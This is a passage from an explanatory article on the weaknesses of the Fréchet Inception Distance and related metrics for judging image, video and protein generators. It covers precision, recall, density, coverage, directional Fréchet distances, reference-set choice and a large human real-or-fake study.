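where *x̂* is the reconstruction, ‖*h*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in the list, and λ sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. Each entry of the list corresponds to one direction in feature space. Because only a few entries are active at a time, researchers hope that each will stand for a single concept.

*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied this method to the early layers of InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues had studied. The method split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings and found detectors for curves at orientations missing from the well-studied curve neurons. The network therefore represented these curves, although no single neuron did. Bozoukov reports that earlier researchers had similar success with polysemantic neurons in mixed5b, one of InceptionV1's last layers.

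*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* compared CLIP's original units with the units of sparse autoencoders. It scores a unit by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, with 1 as the maximum. In each of the five layers tested, the best original unit scored 0.01. The best unit of one kind of sparse autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73, even when the autoencoder had no more units than the layer itself. When people chose which of two groups of images was more focused on a single concept, they agreed with the score 79 percent of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates how much the original units mix concepts, because a unit that is moderately active for most images scores low even if the images that activate it most are all alike.

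Other tests suggest that single units have some meaning. Zimmermann and colleagues showed people images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. For ResNet-50, people were right 83 percent of the time. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, repeated the test but replaced the strongly activating images with moderately activating ones, which give almost no information about the unit. People were still right 60 percent of the time, because they could use the weakly activating images to rule out the wrong answer. People therefore understood the units less well than the original 83 percent suggests, though they did understand something about them.

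Directions from a sparse autoencoder are hard to name reliably, too. Colin and colleagues asked 377 people to point out or describe what such directions respond to in six networks. DINOv2's directions were the hardest to locate in new images, but people were most confident in their descriptions of them. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, made pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute. They found that directions can follow such changes less closely when an autoencoder has more of them, although larger autoencoders did better on the similarity score used for CLIP. Chiaburu and colleagues found that the usual measures of interpretability don't correlate with one another.

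None of these studies examined the pooling-layer features of Inception-v3, so the claim that many of those 2,048 features are polysemantic is an inference from other networks. The inference is fairly safe, because polysemantic features appear both in another Inception network and in CLIP, which is quite different.

### Precision and recall

Even without identifying features, FID can't show whether a generator lacks fidelity or diversity. Unrealistic images and missing kinds of images both change the mean and covariance, and FID combines these changes into one score.

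Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall*, demonstrated this with real photographs. They compared a reference set containing five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with sets containing one to ten classes. FID was lowest at five, as it should be, but about the same for four classes as for six, so it did not distinguish a missing class from an extra one. They also trained two GANs on handwritten digits, with an FID of 49 each. One produced clear images of only some of the ten digits, while the other produced poor images of all ten.

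Some researchers have proposed using two numbers, precision and recall, instead of a single distance. Precision is the share of the generated distribution that the real distribution could have produced, and recall is the share of the real distribution that the generator could have produced. If half of the real images are hens and half are cocks, a generator that draws only perfect hens has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5.

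It is less clear what to do when nothing is missing but the proportions are wrong. If a generator draws 90 percent hens and 10 percent cocks, one could count the surplus hens against precision or the shortage of cocks against recall. Sajjadi and colleagues therefore report a whole curve of trade-offs. They sort the features of all the images into 20 clusters and compare the real share *P* of each cluster with the generated share *Q*. For every positive value of λ, the curve has a point with

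precision = Σ min(λ*P*, *Q*) and recall = precision/λ,

where the sum runs over the clusters. For the hens and cocks, λ = 1 gives 0.6 for both. Setting λ to 1.8 gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.56, and setting it to 0.2 gives a precision of 0.2 and a recall of 1.

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues replaced the curve with two numbers in their 2019 paper. They draw a sphere around the feature vector of each real image, just large enough to reach its third-nearest real neighbour. The spheres approximate the region that real images occupy, and precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one sphere. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside spheres drawn the same way around the generated images. They used 50,000 images of each kind and features from VGG-16, another ImageNet classifier, but found that Inception features gave very similar results.

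Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested their precision and recall measure on four versions of StyleGAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN2, trained on FFHQ faces. Two versions had nearly the same FID, but one produced good faces with limited variety, while nearly all the faces from the other had visible defects. The second had much lower precision and higher recall. The version with the best FID also produced some distorted faces. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that FID puts a lot of weight on variety, and say they can't think of an application where the version with the defective faces would be preferable. The curves of Sajjadi and colleagues did worse than FID here, since that version scored as essentially perfect on them.

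### Density and coverage

*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (Naeem, Oh and colleagues, 2020) addresses a weakness of the spheres. An unusual image is far from its neighbours, so its sphere is large. One unusual real photograph can make many bad generated images count as realistic, and a few unusual generated images can make a generator appear to cover real photographs it cannot produce. Even without outliers, two samples from the same 64-dimensional Gaussian had a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.67, although both should be close to 1.

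Naeem and colleagues draw spheres only around the real images, reaching to the *k*-th nearest real neighbour, and define two new measures:

- **Density** is the average number of real spheres that contain a generated image, divided by *k*. An image inside one outlier's sphere now adds only 1/*k*, while an image in a crowded region adds more.
- **Coverage** is the share of real images whose sphere contains at least one generated image.

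If the two sets come from the same distribution, the expected density is exactly 1 and the expected coverage is slightly below 1. A real image is uncovered only when its *k* nearest neighbours, among all the real and generated images, are all real. In two large sets of equal size, each neighbour is real with a probability of one half, so the expected coverage is 1 − 1/2ᵏ. Naeem and colleagues recommend *k* = 5 and 10,000 images of each kind, which gives an expected coverage of 0.969 for any encoder and any data.

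They also took real images of handwritten digits and gradually replaced the images of 1 through 9 with images of 0. Recall didn't reflect the loss until more than 90 percent of the images were zeros, while coverage fell steadily.

Later work found faults in these measures too. Density can exceed 1, so high scores for good images can offset low scores for bad ones. Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, give an example with three generated images. Two lie in a crowded region and score 1.5 each, the third resembles nothing real and scores 0, and the average is a perfect 1. To prevent this, they cap each image's contribution at 1, which lowers the average to 2/3, and limit the size of the largest spheres. They also calibrate both measures, so that a score of 0.8 means the set is as good as one with 80 percent real images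 and 20 percent bad ones. Räisä and colleagues had called for a meaningful scale of this kind after they put six pairs of fidelity and diversity measures through simple tests with known answers and found that every measure failed many of them.

Precision, recall, density and coverage can show that a generator lacks variety, but not what kind of variety. Computing coverage for each ImageNet category could show which categories lack it, but Stein and colleagues point out that about 100 generated images per category are too few for reliable estimates. These sphere-based measures also depend only on distances between feature vectors, so rotating the feature space does not change them, and they don't single out particular features either.

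Losing a rare feature has little effect on these measures too. In Vashist and colleagues' test, the average distance from a real photograph to its nearest neighbour on Inception features was 10.59. If two photographs at that distance also differed by 1 in an independent rare feature, the distance would increase only to 10.64. The nearest neighbours of a photograph with the feature are therefore mostly photographs without it, and its sphere is large enough to include them. Generated images without the feature can fall inside the same sphere, so coverage would hardly change if the generator never produced the feature.

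## Can the distance be traced to particular feature directions?

The means and covariances used to compute an FID also determine how much of the distance lies along any feature direction, so an evaluator can calculate this without generating or encoding more images. In October 2026, Yunghee Lee and Jaeyeon Kim derived a way to do this in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* and applied it to images, videos and proteins. They call the part of the distance along one direction the directional Fréchet distance.

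### Splitting the distance

The method starts from the cheapest way to move one Gaussian onto the other, whose average cost is the FID. For a single feature, this sends a value *x* to

T(*x*) = *b* + (*t*/*s*)(*x* − *a*),

where *a* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation on the real images, and *b* and *t* those on the generated ones. In the earlier example (means of 5 and 7, standard deviations of 3 and 2), it moves 8 to 9.

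With many features, a matrix *L* takes the place of the ratio *t*/*s*:

T(*x*) = μ₂ + *L*(*x* − μ₁), with *L* = Σ₁^(−½) (Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½ Σ₁^(−½).

Subscript 1 stands for the real images and 2 for the generated ones. *L* stretches or squeezes the cloud of real feature vectors along a set of perpendicular axes until its covariance is Σ₂, and the rest of the formula moves the cloud's centre to μ₂. T is called the optimal transport map.

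Each point *x* is displaced by *x* − T(*x*), which is a list of 2,048 numbers. Multiplying these numbers in pairs and averaging the products over all the points gives a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns:

M = average of (*x* − T(*x*))(*x* − T(*x*))ᵀ.

The directional Fréchet distance along a unit vector *w* is then

FD(*w*) = *w*ᵀM*w*,

which is the average squared displacement measured along *w* alone.

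These parts add up to the whole because of Pythagoras' theorem. If a point moves 3 units east and 4 units north, the squared distance is 9 + 16 = 25. Along north-east and north-west, the same movement is 4.95 and 0.71 units, and the squares again add up to 25. The squares have the same total along any complete set of perpendicular directions (an orthonormal basis), and so do their averages over many points. The directional distances along any 2,048 perpendicular unit vectors therefore add up to exactly the FID.

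Lee and Kim use the eigenvectors of M as their directions. The first, *e*₁, has the largest directional distance of any direction. The second, *e*₂, has the largest of any direction perpendicular to *e*₁, and so on. Deriving the directions from the discrepancy itself is one answer to the problem that FID has no preferred features, but it doesn't establish what the directions mean.

The matrix M comes from earlier work on optimal transport. In *Subspace Robust Wasserstein Distances*, Paty and Cuturi (2019) used its largest eigenvalues to define a new kind of distance. Lee and Kim instead split the existing score into parts.

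### The three generators

The method separates some of the faults of generators A, B and C, which all had a Fréchet distance of 1. The table gives each generator's directional distance along the two original features and along their two mixtures:

| Direction | A (too much grass) | B (grass varies too much) | C (grass and dogs too correlated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Dogs | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
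| (grass + dogs)/√2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| (grass − dogs)/√2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

The first two rows add up to 1 for every generator, and so do the last two. C's eigenvectors are the difference and the sum of the grass and dog features. The difference accounts for 83 percent of the distance and the sum for 17 percent. This split correctly identifies the relation between the two features as the fault.

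A and B have the same matrix M, so its eigenvectors can't distinguish a shift in the mean from a change in spread. But M is itself a sum of two parts, which gives

FD(*w*) = (*w*ᵀδ)² + *w*ᵀ(*I* − *L*)Σ₁(*I* − *L*)*w*,

where δ is μ₁ − μ₂ and *I* is the identity matrix. All of A's distance is in the first term, which comes from the means, and all of B's is in the second, which comes from the covariances. Even this split doesn't show whether B's images vary too much or too little. For that, Lee and Kim compare the real and generated values along each direction. They report the difference between the means in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*) and the ratio of the variances.

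C also shows how a directional distance can mislead. Half of its distance lies along grass and half along dogs, although each feature has the right mean and standard deviation by itself. The map moves both features at once. It sends a picture with grass at 1 and dogs at 0 to grass at 0.75 and dogs at 0.66, because C's lawns usually have dogs on them. A large FD(*w*) therefore doesn't prove that the values along *w* have the wrong distribution. In general, FD(*w*) lies between the two sides of the earlier inequality:

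(*a* − *b*)² + (*s* − *t*)² ≤ FD(*w*) ≤ FID,

where the left side compares the values along *w* alone.

### A case where better samples raise FID

Lee and Kim developed the method to explain a puzzle from Yunghee Lee's earlier work. In *Tortoise and Hare Guidance*, Lee, Pak and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image model, to generate images from the captions in COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. They measured FID against the COCO photographs and scored each image with ImageReward, a model trained on human feedback to predict which images people prefer for a given prompt.

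| Sampling steps | Guidance scale | FID (lower is better) | ImageReward (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.5 | 13.37 | 0.101 |
| 35 | 7.5 | 13.34 | 0.127 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 14.13 | 0.148 |
| 50 | 2.5 | 8.44 | −0.286 |
| 50 | 4.5 | 10.64 | 0.007 |
| 50 | 8.5 | 14.90 | 0.174 |

The two scores give conflicting results for guidance throughout the range. Someone tuning the guidance scale by FID would choose 2.5, where Lee and colleagues saw degraded details and images that didn't match their prompts well. The conflict over steps is smaller but more surprising, because extra steps only make the sampler's calculation more accurate and so should do no harm.

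### Naming the directions

To find which directions contribute most to the distance, Lee and Kim compared 30,000 COCO photographs with images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 had generated from the photographs' captions in 50 steps. The FID was 14.6. The first eigenvector accounted for 24.0 percent of it, the second for 3.8 percent and the third for 2.5 percent.

An eigenvector is only a list of 2,048 weights, so Lee and Kim used CLIP to connect these directions with words. They wrote prompts for the two extremes of 24 photographic concepts. For "composition simplicity", for example, one extreme was a single clean subject and the other a cluttered scene. For each concept they then took these steps:

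1. Use CLIP to rank the COCO photographs from one extreme to the other.
2. Take the top and bottom 10 percent of the ranking.
3. Subtract the average Inception features of one group from those of the other, and scale the result to length 1.

The result is a direction in Inception's feature space for each concept. Finally, they approximated each eigenvector *e* by a weighted sum of the concept directions, choosing the weights β to minimise

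‖*e* − *W*β‖²/2*D* + α‖β‖₁,

where the columns of *W* are the concept directions and *D* is the number of features. The second term works like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, leaving only a few concepts with non-zero weights. The cosine between the eigenvector and its approximation measures the fit, with 1 for a perfect match.

The 24 concepts barely fitted the third eigenvector (0.17), so Lee and Kim tried a second dictionary, made of the weights that Inception's final layer uses to compute the score for each ImageNet class.

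| Direction | Share of FID | Main concepts | Cosine | How the generated images differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *e*₁ | 24.0% | Composition simplicity | 0.74 | Mean shifted 0.69 standard deviations towards simple images |
| *e*₂ | 3.8% | Brightness, weather, crowds, indoors or outdoors | 0.49 | 0.56 times the real variance |
| *e*₃ | 2.5% | Dungeness crab, mashed potato, burrito | 0.40 | 1.16 times the real variance |

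According to this analysis, the model's pictures are on average simpler than COCO's and more often show a single object. They also vary less than COCO's in lighting and setting, and slightly more in food.

Some of the names fit much better than others. The square of the cosine is the share of an eigenvector's squared length that its approximation captures, which is 55 percent for *e*₁, 24 percent for *e*₂ and 16 percent for *e*₃. An approximation built from 24 unrelated concepts would capture about 1 percent of a random direction in 2,048 dimensions (a cosine of about 0.11). "Composition simplicity" is a reasonable but incomplete name for the first direction, and the other two names describe only a small part of theirs.

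Lee and Kim also measured the composition-simplicity direction itself. It accounts for 10.9 percent of FID, less than half of the 24.0 percent for the eigenvector *e*₁. The 10.9 percent is the safer estimate of the concept's share, since *e*₁ also contains much besides composition simplicity.

An evaluator could have found nearly the same direction as the first eigenvector by subtracting one mean vector from the other, since the cosine between the two is 0.99. The decomposition adds that direction's share of the distance and the directions after it, which come almost entirely from the covariances.

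Two other results support the finding about simplicity. When DINOv2 features replaced Inception's, composition simplicity was again the main concept in the first eigenvector, though that eigenvector accounted for only 14.0 percent of the distance and the fit was weaker (0.41). Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*, describe "overly simplified image compositions" as a side effect of the usual kind of guidance, which Lee and Kim also used, at a scale of 7.5. This guidance pushes each image away from what the model would generate without a prompt. Karras and colleagues explain that generating with and without a prompt are different tasks, so the push can overshoot the images the prompt calls for. They got better results by pushing away from the output of a smaller, less trained version of the model given the same prompt.

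### Where the extra distance comes from

Lee and Kim then generated eight sets of images, with 15 to 50 steps, and measured each set's distance along the eigenvectors of the 50-step comparison. For each direction, they fitted a line to the distance along it against the total FID. Because these distances add up to FID, the slopes add up to 1, and each slope is the share of the change in FID that lies along that direction.

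The slope for *e*₁ was 0.66, so about two thirds of the rise in FID lay along this direction, which is named after composition simplicity. The composition-simplicity direction by itself had a slope of 0.39. The slopes for *e*₂ and *e*₃ were 0.03 and 0.02. As the number of steps grew, the average generated image moved further from the average COCO photograph along *e*₁, from 0.58 to 0.69 standard deviations.

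"Two thirds" is a share of the net change, which combines a larger rise with a partly offsetting fall. The slopes of the first 440 or so eigenvectors add up to 1.62, and those of the remaining 1,600 to −0.62. Extra steps reduced the variance of the generated images along these remaining eigenvectors by about 1.5 percent, which brought the images slightly closer to the photographs. *e*₁ accounts for about 40 percent of the gross rise.

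This explains which feature directions FID rose along, but not whether the images improved. ImageReward is a stand-in for human judgement and may rate simple pictures with one clear subject more highly, in which case the same drift could raise both scores. Lee and Kim's evidence is also a correlation across eight settings of one model. A stronger test would be to make the generated scenes more cluttered, for example by selecting images, and check whether the distance along *e*₁ falls.

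### The choice of reference set

The same change to a generator can raise FID against one reference set and lower it against another. Lee and Pak showed this in May 2026 by running Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 15 to 50 steps on captions for six reference sets. The sets were FFHQ, ImageNet, COCO, CelebA-HQ (faces), Flickr30K (everyday scenes) and MJHQ-30K (polished images generated with Midjourney).

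They described each set by two numbers computed from its Inception features. One is based on the distance from each image to its 80th nearest neighbour, which is small when the images resemble one another. The other, the effective rank, measures how many directions the features spread over. To compute it, they scaled the feature matrix's singular values to add up to 1 and took the exponential of their entropy. If the features varied equally in *r* directions and not at all in others, the effective rank would be *r*.

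| Reference set | Typical distance to 80th neighbour | Effective rank | FID with more steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA-HQ | 10.6 | 1,220 | Falls |
| FFHQ | 11.9 | 1,243 | Falls |
| COCO | 14.4 | 1,337 | Rises |
| ImageNet | 14.6 | 1,431 | Rises |
| MJHQ-30K | 15.5 | 1,341 | Nearly flat |
| Flickr30K | 16.4 | 1,341 | Rises |

In a statistical model of these trends, neighbour distances explained 70.7 percent of the variation between the sets and effective rank explained 66.1 percent. The pattern persisted with KID and with DINOv2 features, so neither the Fréchet formula nor the Inception network alone accounts for it.

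Lee and Pak also compared FID with precision and recall. On the two sets of faces, FID tracked precision more closely, with an *R*² of 0.99 for FFHQ and 0.95 for CelebA-HQ. On COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, it tracked recall more closely, with an *R*² between 0.83 and 0.95. So on varied photographs, FID can get worse because the generator covers less of their range, even as individual images become more realistic.

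The percentages make the explanation by spread look stronger than it is. The table has only six reference sets, and the difference is mostly between the two face sets and the other four. Of those four, MJHQ-30K is more scattered than COCO or ImageNet, yet its FID hardly changed. Lee and Pak's mathematical model doesn't produce a reversal either. In it, real features vary equally in *r* of *D* directions, and the generator adds noise of variance λ² in all *D*. The Fréchet distance is then about (*D* − *r*)λ² for small λ. Noise therefore adds less to the distance when the real images vary in many directions, but removing it always lowers the distance. Lee and Pak also acknowledge that Stable Diffusion 1.5 may be better at some subjects than others.

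The directional distances offer a more specific explanation. Lee and Kim repeated their analysis on the same six sets and found that extra steps moved the average generated image in a similar direction each time, with cosines between 0.52 and 0.88. Along *e*₁, this movement was away from the real average for COCO, Flickr30K, ImageNet and MJHQ-30K, but towards it for the two sets of faces, perhaps because a portrait is already a simple picture of one subject. Outside the leading directions, extra steps lowered the distance by a comparable amount on all six sets. This fall cancelled the rise on MJHQ-30K but was too small to do so on COCO, Flickr30K and ImageNet.

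The same adjustment can therefore raise or lower FID, depending on where the reference photographs lie. Lee and Pak recommend concentrated sets such as FFHQ, or reporting their two measures of spread alongside FID. But FFHQ would be a poor choice for testing how well a model draws street scenes, and it would bring back the problem of fringe classes.

### Appearance and flicker in video

Ge and colleagues measured how much the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) responds to flicker when computed with its usual encoder, an action classifier called I3D. They made two distorted copies of the same real videos. In one, they warped or blurred every frame of a clip in the same way. In the other, they varied the distortion from frame to frame at the same strength, which made the picture flicker. The two copies were about equally distorted when judged by individual frames, with FIDs that differed by about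 1 percent at most. Across six collections of videos, the flicker raised FVD by anywhere from only 3.6 percent, on talking faces, to 35.7 percent, on time-lapse films of the sky.

The weakness can give the worse of two real generators the better score. When Ge and colleagues replaced one component of the video generator StyleGAN-V, the motion in its 128-frame clips became repetitive, but FVD improved from 190.82 to 172.71. With features from VideoMAE-v2, a network that learned largely by filling in hidden parts of videos, the distance rose from 332.80 to 616.74.

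Lee and Kim rebuilt the two kinds of distorted video from 2,048 clips of human actions. They took the ten leading directions of the displacement between the original and the steadily distorted clips, which represent appearance, and the ten leading directions between the steadily distorted and the flickering clips, which represent flicker. These directions get their meaning from the experiment, so they need no dictionary of concepts. The table shows how much of the distance between the original and the flickering clips lay along each group, at medium strength:

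| Encoder and distortion | Appearance directions | Flicker directions |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, motion blur | 66% | 27% |
| I3D, warping | 65% | 50% |
| VideoMAE-v2, motion blur | 18% | 61% |
| VideoMAE-v2, warping | 28% | 55% |

With I3D, most of the distance comes from the damage to single frames, while with VideoMAE-v2 most comes from the flicker. This agrees with Ge and colleagues' conclusion and locates the effect in the features.

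The two shares for I3D and warping add up to more than 100 percent because the groups overlap. The directions "grass" and "grass minus dogs" also overlap, since they are not perpendicular, and generator C has directional distances of 0.50 and 0.83 along them. To check the effect of the overlap between groups, Lee and Kim removed from each group whatever it shared with the other. The order stayed the same for motion blur with both encoders, but I3D's result for warping depended on which group they removed the shared part from, so the evidence for warping is weaker.

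They also tried the method on ModelScope, a text-to-video generator. For the motion-blur directions, appearance accounted for 29 percent of the I3D distance and flicker for 15 percent, while each accounted for just under 10 percent of the VideoMAE-v2 distance. Together, the two groups accounted for only 18 to 38 percent of the distance, depending on the encoder and the distortion. Most of the distance between ModelScope's clips and real ones therefore has little to do with these artificial distortions. Some of it may be sampling error, since 2,048 clips are few for estimating the covariance of VideoMAE-v2's 1,408 features.

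### Regularity in generated proteins

Researchers also use the Fréchet distance to judge programs that design proteins, which are chains of amino acids that fold into three-dimensional shapes. Parts of a chain may wind into spirals (alpha helices) or lie side by side as strands (beta sheets), and irregular stretches called coil connect them. The usual test of a generated shape is designability, meaning that software can find a sequence of amino acids that it predicts will fold into that shape. *Protein FID* (Faltings, Stark and colleagues, 2025) reports that shapes from the generator MultiFlow pass this test 99 percent of the time, while about a quarter of the natural structures tested fail it. A generator could also pass without producing any beta sheets.

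Faltings and colleagues therefore proposed Protein FID. It takes features from ESM3, a model trained on proteins, reduces their 1,536 dimensions to the 32 directions with the most variation, and compares the generated structures with nearly 5,000 natural ones. Natural proteins outside the reference set scored much better than the output of any of the three generators tested. To find out why, Faltings and colleagues calculated how giving each MultiFlow structure slightly more weight would change FID. The structures that raised it most were all large bundles of helices, which fitted earlier reports that generators produce too few beta sheets. They added that the distance doesn't depend only on the shortage of beta sheets, because some of the structures that raised it also contained beta sheets.

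Lee and Kim applied their method to a newer generator, La-Proteina. One direction accounted for 66 percent of Protein FID, and the next two for 14 and 4 percent. They built a dictionary from geometric properties of natural proteins, and the first direction fitted it with a cosine of 0.72. The main component of that direction was a lack of coil. They named the direction "structural regularity", because the generated proteins were compact and idealised, 3.2 standard deviations from the natural average. A direction running from mainly helical proteins to mainly sheet-like ones accounted for only 5.5 percent, even though 58 percent of La-Proteina's structures had no beta sheet at all. Lee and Kim conclude that Protein FID responds far more to excessive regularity than to missing beta sheets.

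But comparing 66 percent with 5.5 percent exaggerates the difference. The 66 percent is the share of the first eigenvector, which by construction has the largest share of any direction, while the 5.5 percent is the share of a direction defined by a concept. A fairer comparison would use the direction for coil. Its cosine with the first eigenvector is −0.46, so it must account for at least 14 percent of the distance (0.46² × 66 percent). That is still more than 5.5 percent, but by less than the factor of twelve in the original comparison.

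The alpha-versus-beta and coil concepts are also hard to tell apart in this feature space. The alpha-versus-beta direction is almost exactly opposite to the helix direction (cosine −0.98), which is almost opposite to the coil direction (−0.96), so the cosine between the alpha-versus-beta and coil directions must be at least 0.88. When concepts overlap this much, the fit can shift weight from one to another. Contact order, which measures how far apart along the chain a protein's touching parts are, got a weight of +0.53 in the first direction, although its own direction points slightly the other way. Lee and Kim describe this weight as a correction among correlated concepts. The result shows that a single direction dominates Protein FID, but "structural regularity" describes that direction more loosely than a reader would expect from the 66 percent. The result also comes from a different generator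 than the one whose structures Faltings and colleagues examined.

### The unnamed remainder

For the COCO images, the three named directions account for 30.3 percent of FID. The other 69.7 percent is spread over 2,045 directions, none of which accounts for more than 2.5 percent. An evaluator could examine more of them, but the fit had already fallen to 0.40 by the third direction, and hundreds of small differences would be hard to summarise even if each direction were named perfectly.

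Part of the remainder comes from sample-size bias, not from the generator. If the bias were as large as for the StyleGAN2 faces and cats discussed earlier, it would add between 1.3 and 1.7 points with 30,000 images in each set, or about a tenth of the 14.6. This bias comes mainly from the covariances, so most of it probably lies in the many small directions. That would make the named directions look slightly less important than they are.

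The method can also only use names from the dictionary that the researchers wrote. If the generated images differed from photographs in the number of fingers on each hand, none of the 24 concepts would describe the difference. The method would report the nearest concepts with a low cosine, or report none. The ImageNet dictionary includes specific objects such as Dungeness crab but lacks broader concepts such as composition, and it fitted *e*₁ with a cosine of only 0.16. The eigenvectors and their shares don't depend on the dictionary, so a poor name doesn't change the measured size of the discrepancy. The attribute-based scores in a later section start from features that can be named.

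The directional distance misses differences beyond the mean and covariance, whichever dictionary is used. Chen constructed two-peaked features with the same mean and covariance as real ones. For these features, the transport map leaves every point where it is, so M is zero and the directional distance is zero along every direction, including the one in which the features split into two peaks.

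## Does a lower distance mean more realistic images, and do newer networks help?

Splitting the distance by direction shows which features differ, but not whether people would notice the difference. Lee and Kim used ImageReward as a stand-in for human judgement. To find out whether a lower FID means more realistic images, researchers have to ask enough people that one person's quirks don't decide the result.

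### Forty-one generators and a thousand people

In 2023, Stein and colleagues ran the largest such test, using 41 generators of several kinds, each trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, FFHQ faces or LSUN bedroom photographs. They ran each generator with the checkpoint and settings that gave its lowest FID, except for one extra version described below.

Each participant tested one generator. They saw one picture at a time, decided whether it was a real photograph from the training set or a generated image, and then saw the correct answer. After 40 practice pictures, they judged another 200, half of them real, with no time limit. At least 25 people tested each generator, and 1,036 people gave more than 207,000 answers in total.

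The result for a generator is its human error rate, the share of wrong answers. An error rate of 50 percent would mean that people could only guess, so higher is better. These are the results for ImageNet, ordered by FID:

| Generator | Type | FID (lower is better) | Human error rate (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-XL/2 | Diffusion | 2.80 | 28.6% |
| StyleGAN-XL | GAN | 2.91 | 15.3% |
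| GigaGAN | GAN | 4.16 | 21.2% |
| LDM | Diffusion | 4.29 | 30.9% |
| ADMG-ADMU | Diffusion | 4.75 | 26.9% |
| ADMG | Diffusion | 5.58 | 24.8% |
| Mask-GIT | Transformer | 5.63 | 18.3% |
| BigGAN | GAN | 7.94 | 15.8% |
| RQ-Transformer | Transformer | 9.71 | 22.3% |
| ADM | Diffusion | 11.84 | 26.6% |
| DiT-XL/2, strong guidance | Diffusion | 17.24 | 33.0% |

Every diffusion model fooled people more often than any GAN or transformer did. The transformers here compose an image from a sequence of codes. FID does not reflect this difference between diffusion models and the others. DiT-XL/2 and StyleGAN-XL have nearly the same FID, but people misjudged almost twice as many pictures in the test of DiT-XL/2. ADM has four times the FID of StyleGAN-XL, yet its images were much harder to tell from photographs.

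Across the 11 models, the correlation between the two columns is about +0.37, whereas it would be strongly negative if a lower FID meant more realistic images. That figure depends heavily on the strongly guided version of DiT-XL/2, which Stein and colleagues deliberately added as a realistic but repetitive generator. Without it, the correlation is close to zero.

Diffusion models also did best on CIFAR-10 and on bedrooms. On faces they did about as well as GANs, though the test included only one diffusion model trained on faces. CIFAR-10, whose images are tiny, was the only dataset on which the usual Inception-based scores correlated strongly with human judgement.

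Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had only their own inspection to show that a Projected GAN could match another GAN's FID with worse faces. The face results from the test by Stein and colleagues also confirm this. Projected GAN and a model called InsGen both had an FID of 3.46 on FFHQ, but the error rate was 12.0 percent for Projected GAN and 25.5 percent for InsGen. On bedrooms, Projected GAN had one of the lowest FIDs, 2.23, and the lowest error rate of all eight models.

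### Could variety explain the disagreement?

The real-or-fake test measures only fidelity, while FID also depends on diversity. The GANs' good FIDs could therefore be accurate if their images were slightly less realistic but covered more of the variety in real images.

To check, Stein and colleagues measured variety within each ImageNet class using the Vendi score, which can be read as an effective number of different images. Dividing a table of similarities between all pairs of *n* images by *n* gives a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1. The score is the exponential of their entropy, the same calculation as the effective rank in the previous section. A set of 100 images would score 1 if they were all identical and 100 if they had nothing in common.

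On DINOv2 features, the average was 15.93 for the training photographs and 14.17 for DiT-XL/2. GigaGAN was much further from the photographs than most of the diffusion models, yet it had a better FID than most of them. Diversity therefore doesn't explain the good FID scores of GANs.

It does account for the last row of the table. Strong guidance cut the Vendi score of DiT-XL/2 from 14.17 to 5.61. People who judge one picture at a time cannot notice that a generator keeps producing nearly the same picture of a hen, so the error rate rose even though the images became less varied. FID correctly penalised this loss of variety, although a sixfold increase is hard to interpret.

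People might also call a picture fake merely because it is unusual, which would count against generators with more variety. Stein and colleagues tested this on the real photographs, each judged by about 13 people. On ImageNet and FFHQ, unusual photographs were no more likely than ordinary ones to be called fake. The bedroom images showed a weak correlation of about 0.1, which disappeared once the researchers removed the 6 percent most often called fake. Some of those were computer renderings that had been included by mistake.

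### What other encoders respond to

Since the Inception network seemed to be at fault, Stein and colleagues repeated the measurements with eight other encoders. They differ mainly in what they learned to do:

- **ConvNeXt** classifies images, like Inception, but has a newer design and trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes.
- **SwAV** and **SimCLR** learn without labels to give similar features to altered versions of the same image.
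- **CLIP** learns to match images with captions.
- **DINOv2** also compares different views of an image, and trained on 142 million pictures.
- **MAE** (masked autoencoder) learns to reconstruct hidden patches of an image from the visible ones. **data2vec** is similar, but predicts features instead of pixels.
- **DreamSim** combines three networks and adjusts them to match people's judgements of which images look alike.

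They applied the heatmap method of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues to all of these except DreamSim. For Inception, the important regions in a portrait were again mostly outside the face, and in a bedroom they covered a single object. Even in ImageNet's own photographs, they covered only limited parts of the image. ConvNeXt's heatmaps were much the same, so a newer classifier with more categories is not enough to solve the problem.

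The heatmaps for CLIP centred on the main objects, such as beds, or on the eyes and lips in a portrait. Stein and colleagues suggest that this is because captions name objects and rarely describe texture or fine detail. The heatmaps for MAE and data2vec spread over textures and shapes, and often gave less weight to the main object. Those for DINOv2 usually covered the structure of the whole image and also picked out the important objects, which Stein and colleagues considered the best balance.

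That last judgement is subjective, and a score can produce sensible-looking heatmaps without working well. But a separate measurement supports the contrast between MAE and CLIP. When Stein and colleagues calculated how varied each ImageNet class is, MAE's results closely followed those from the raw pixels, while CLIP's were closer to Inception's. A distance based on MAE should therefore react more to surface appearance, and one based on CLIP more to which objects are present.

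### The gain from changing the encoder

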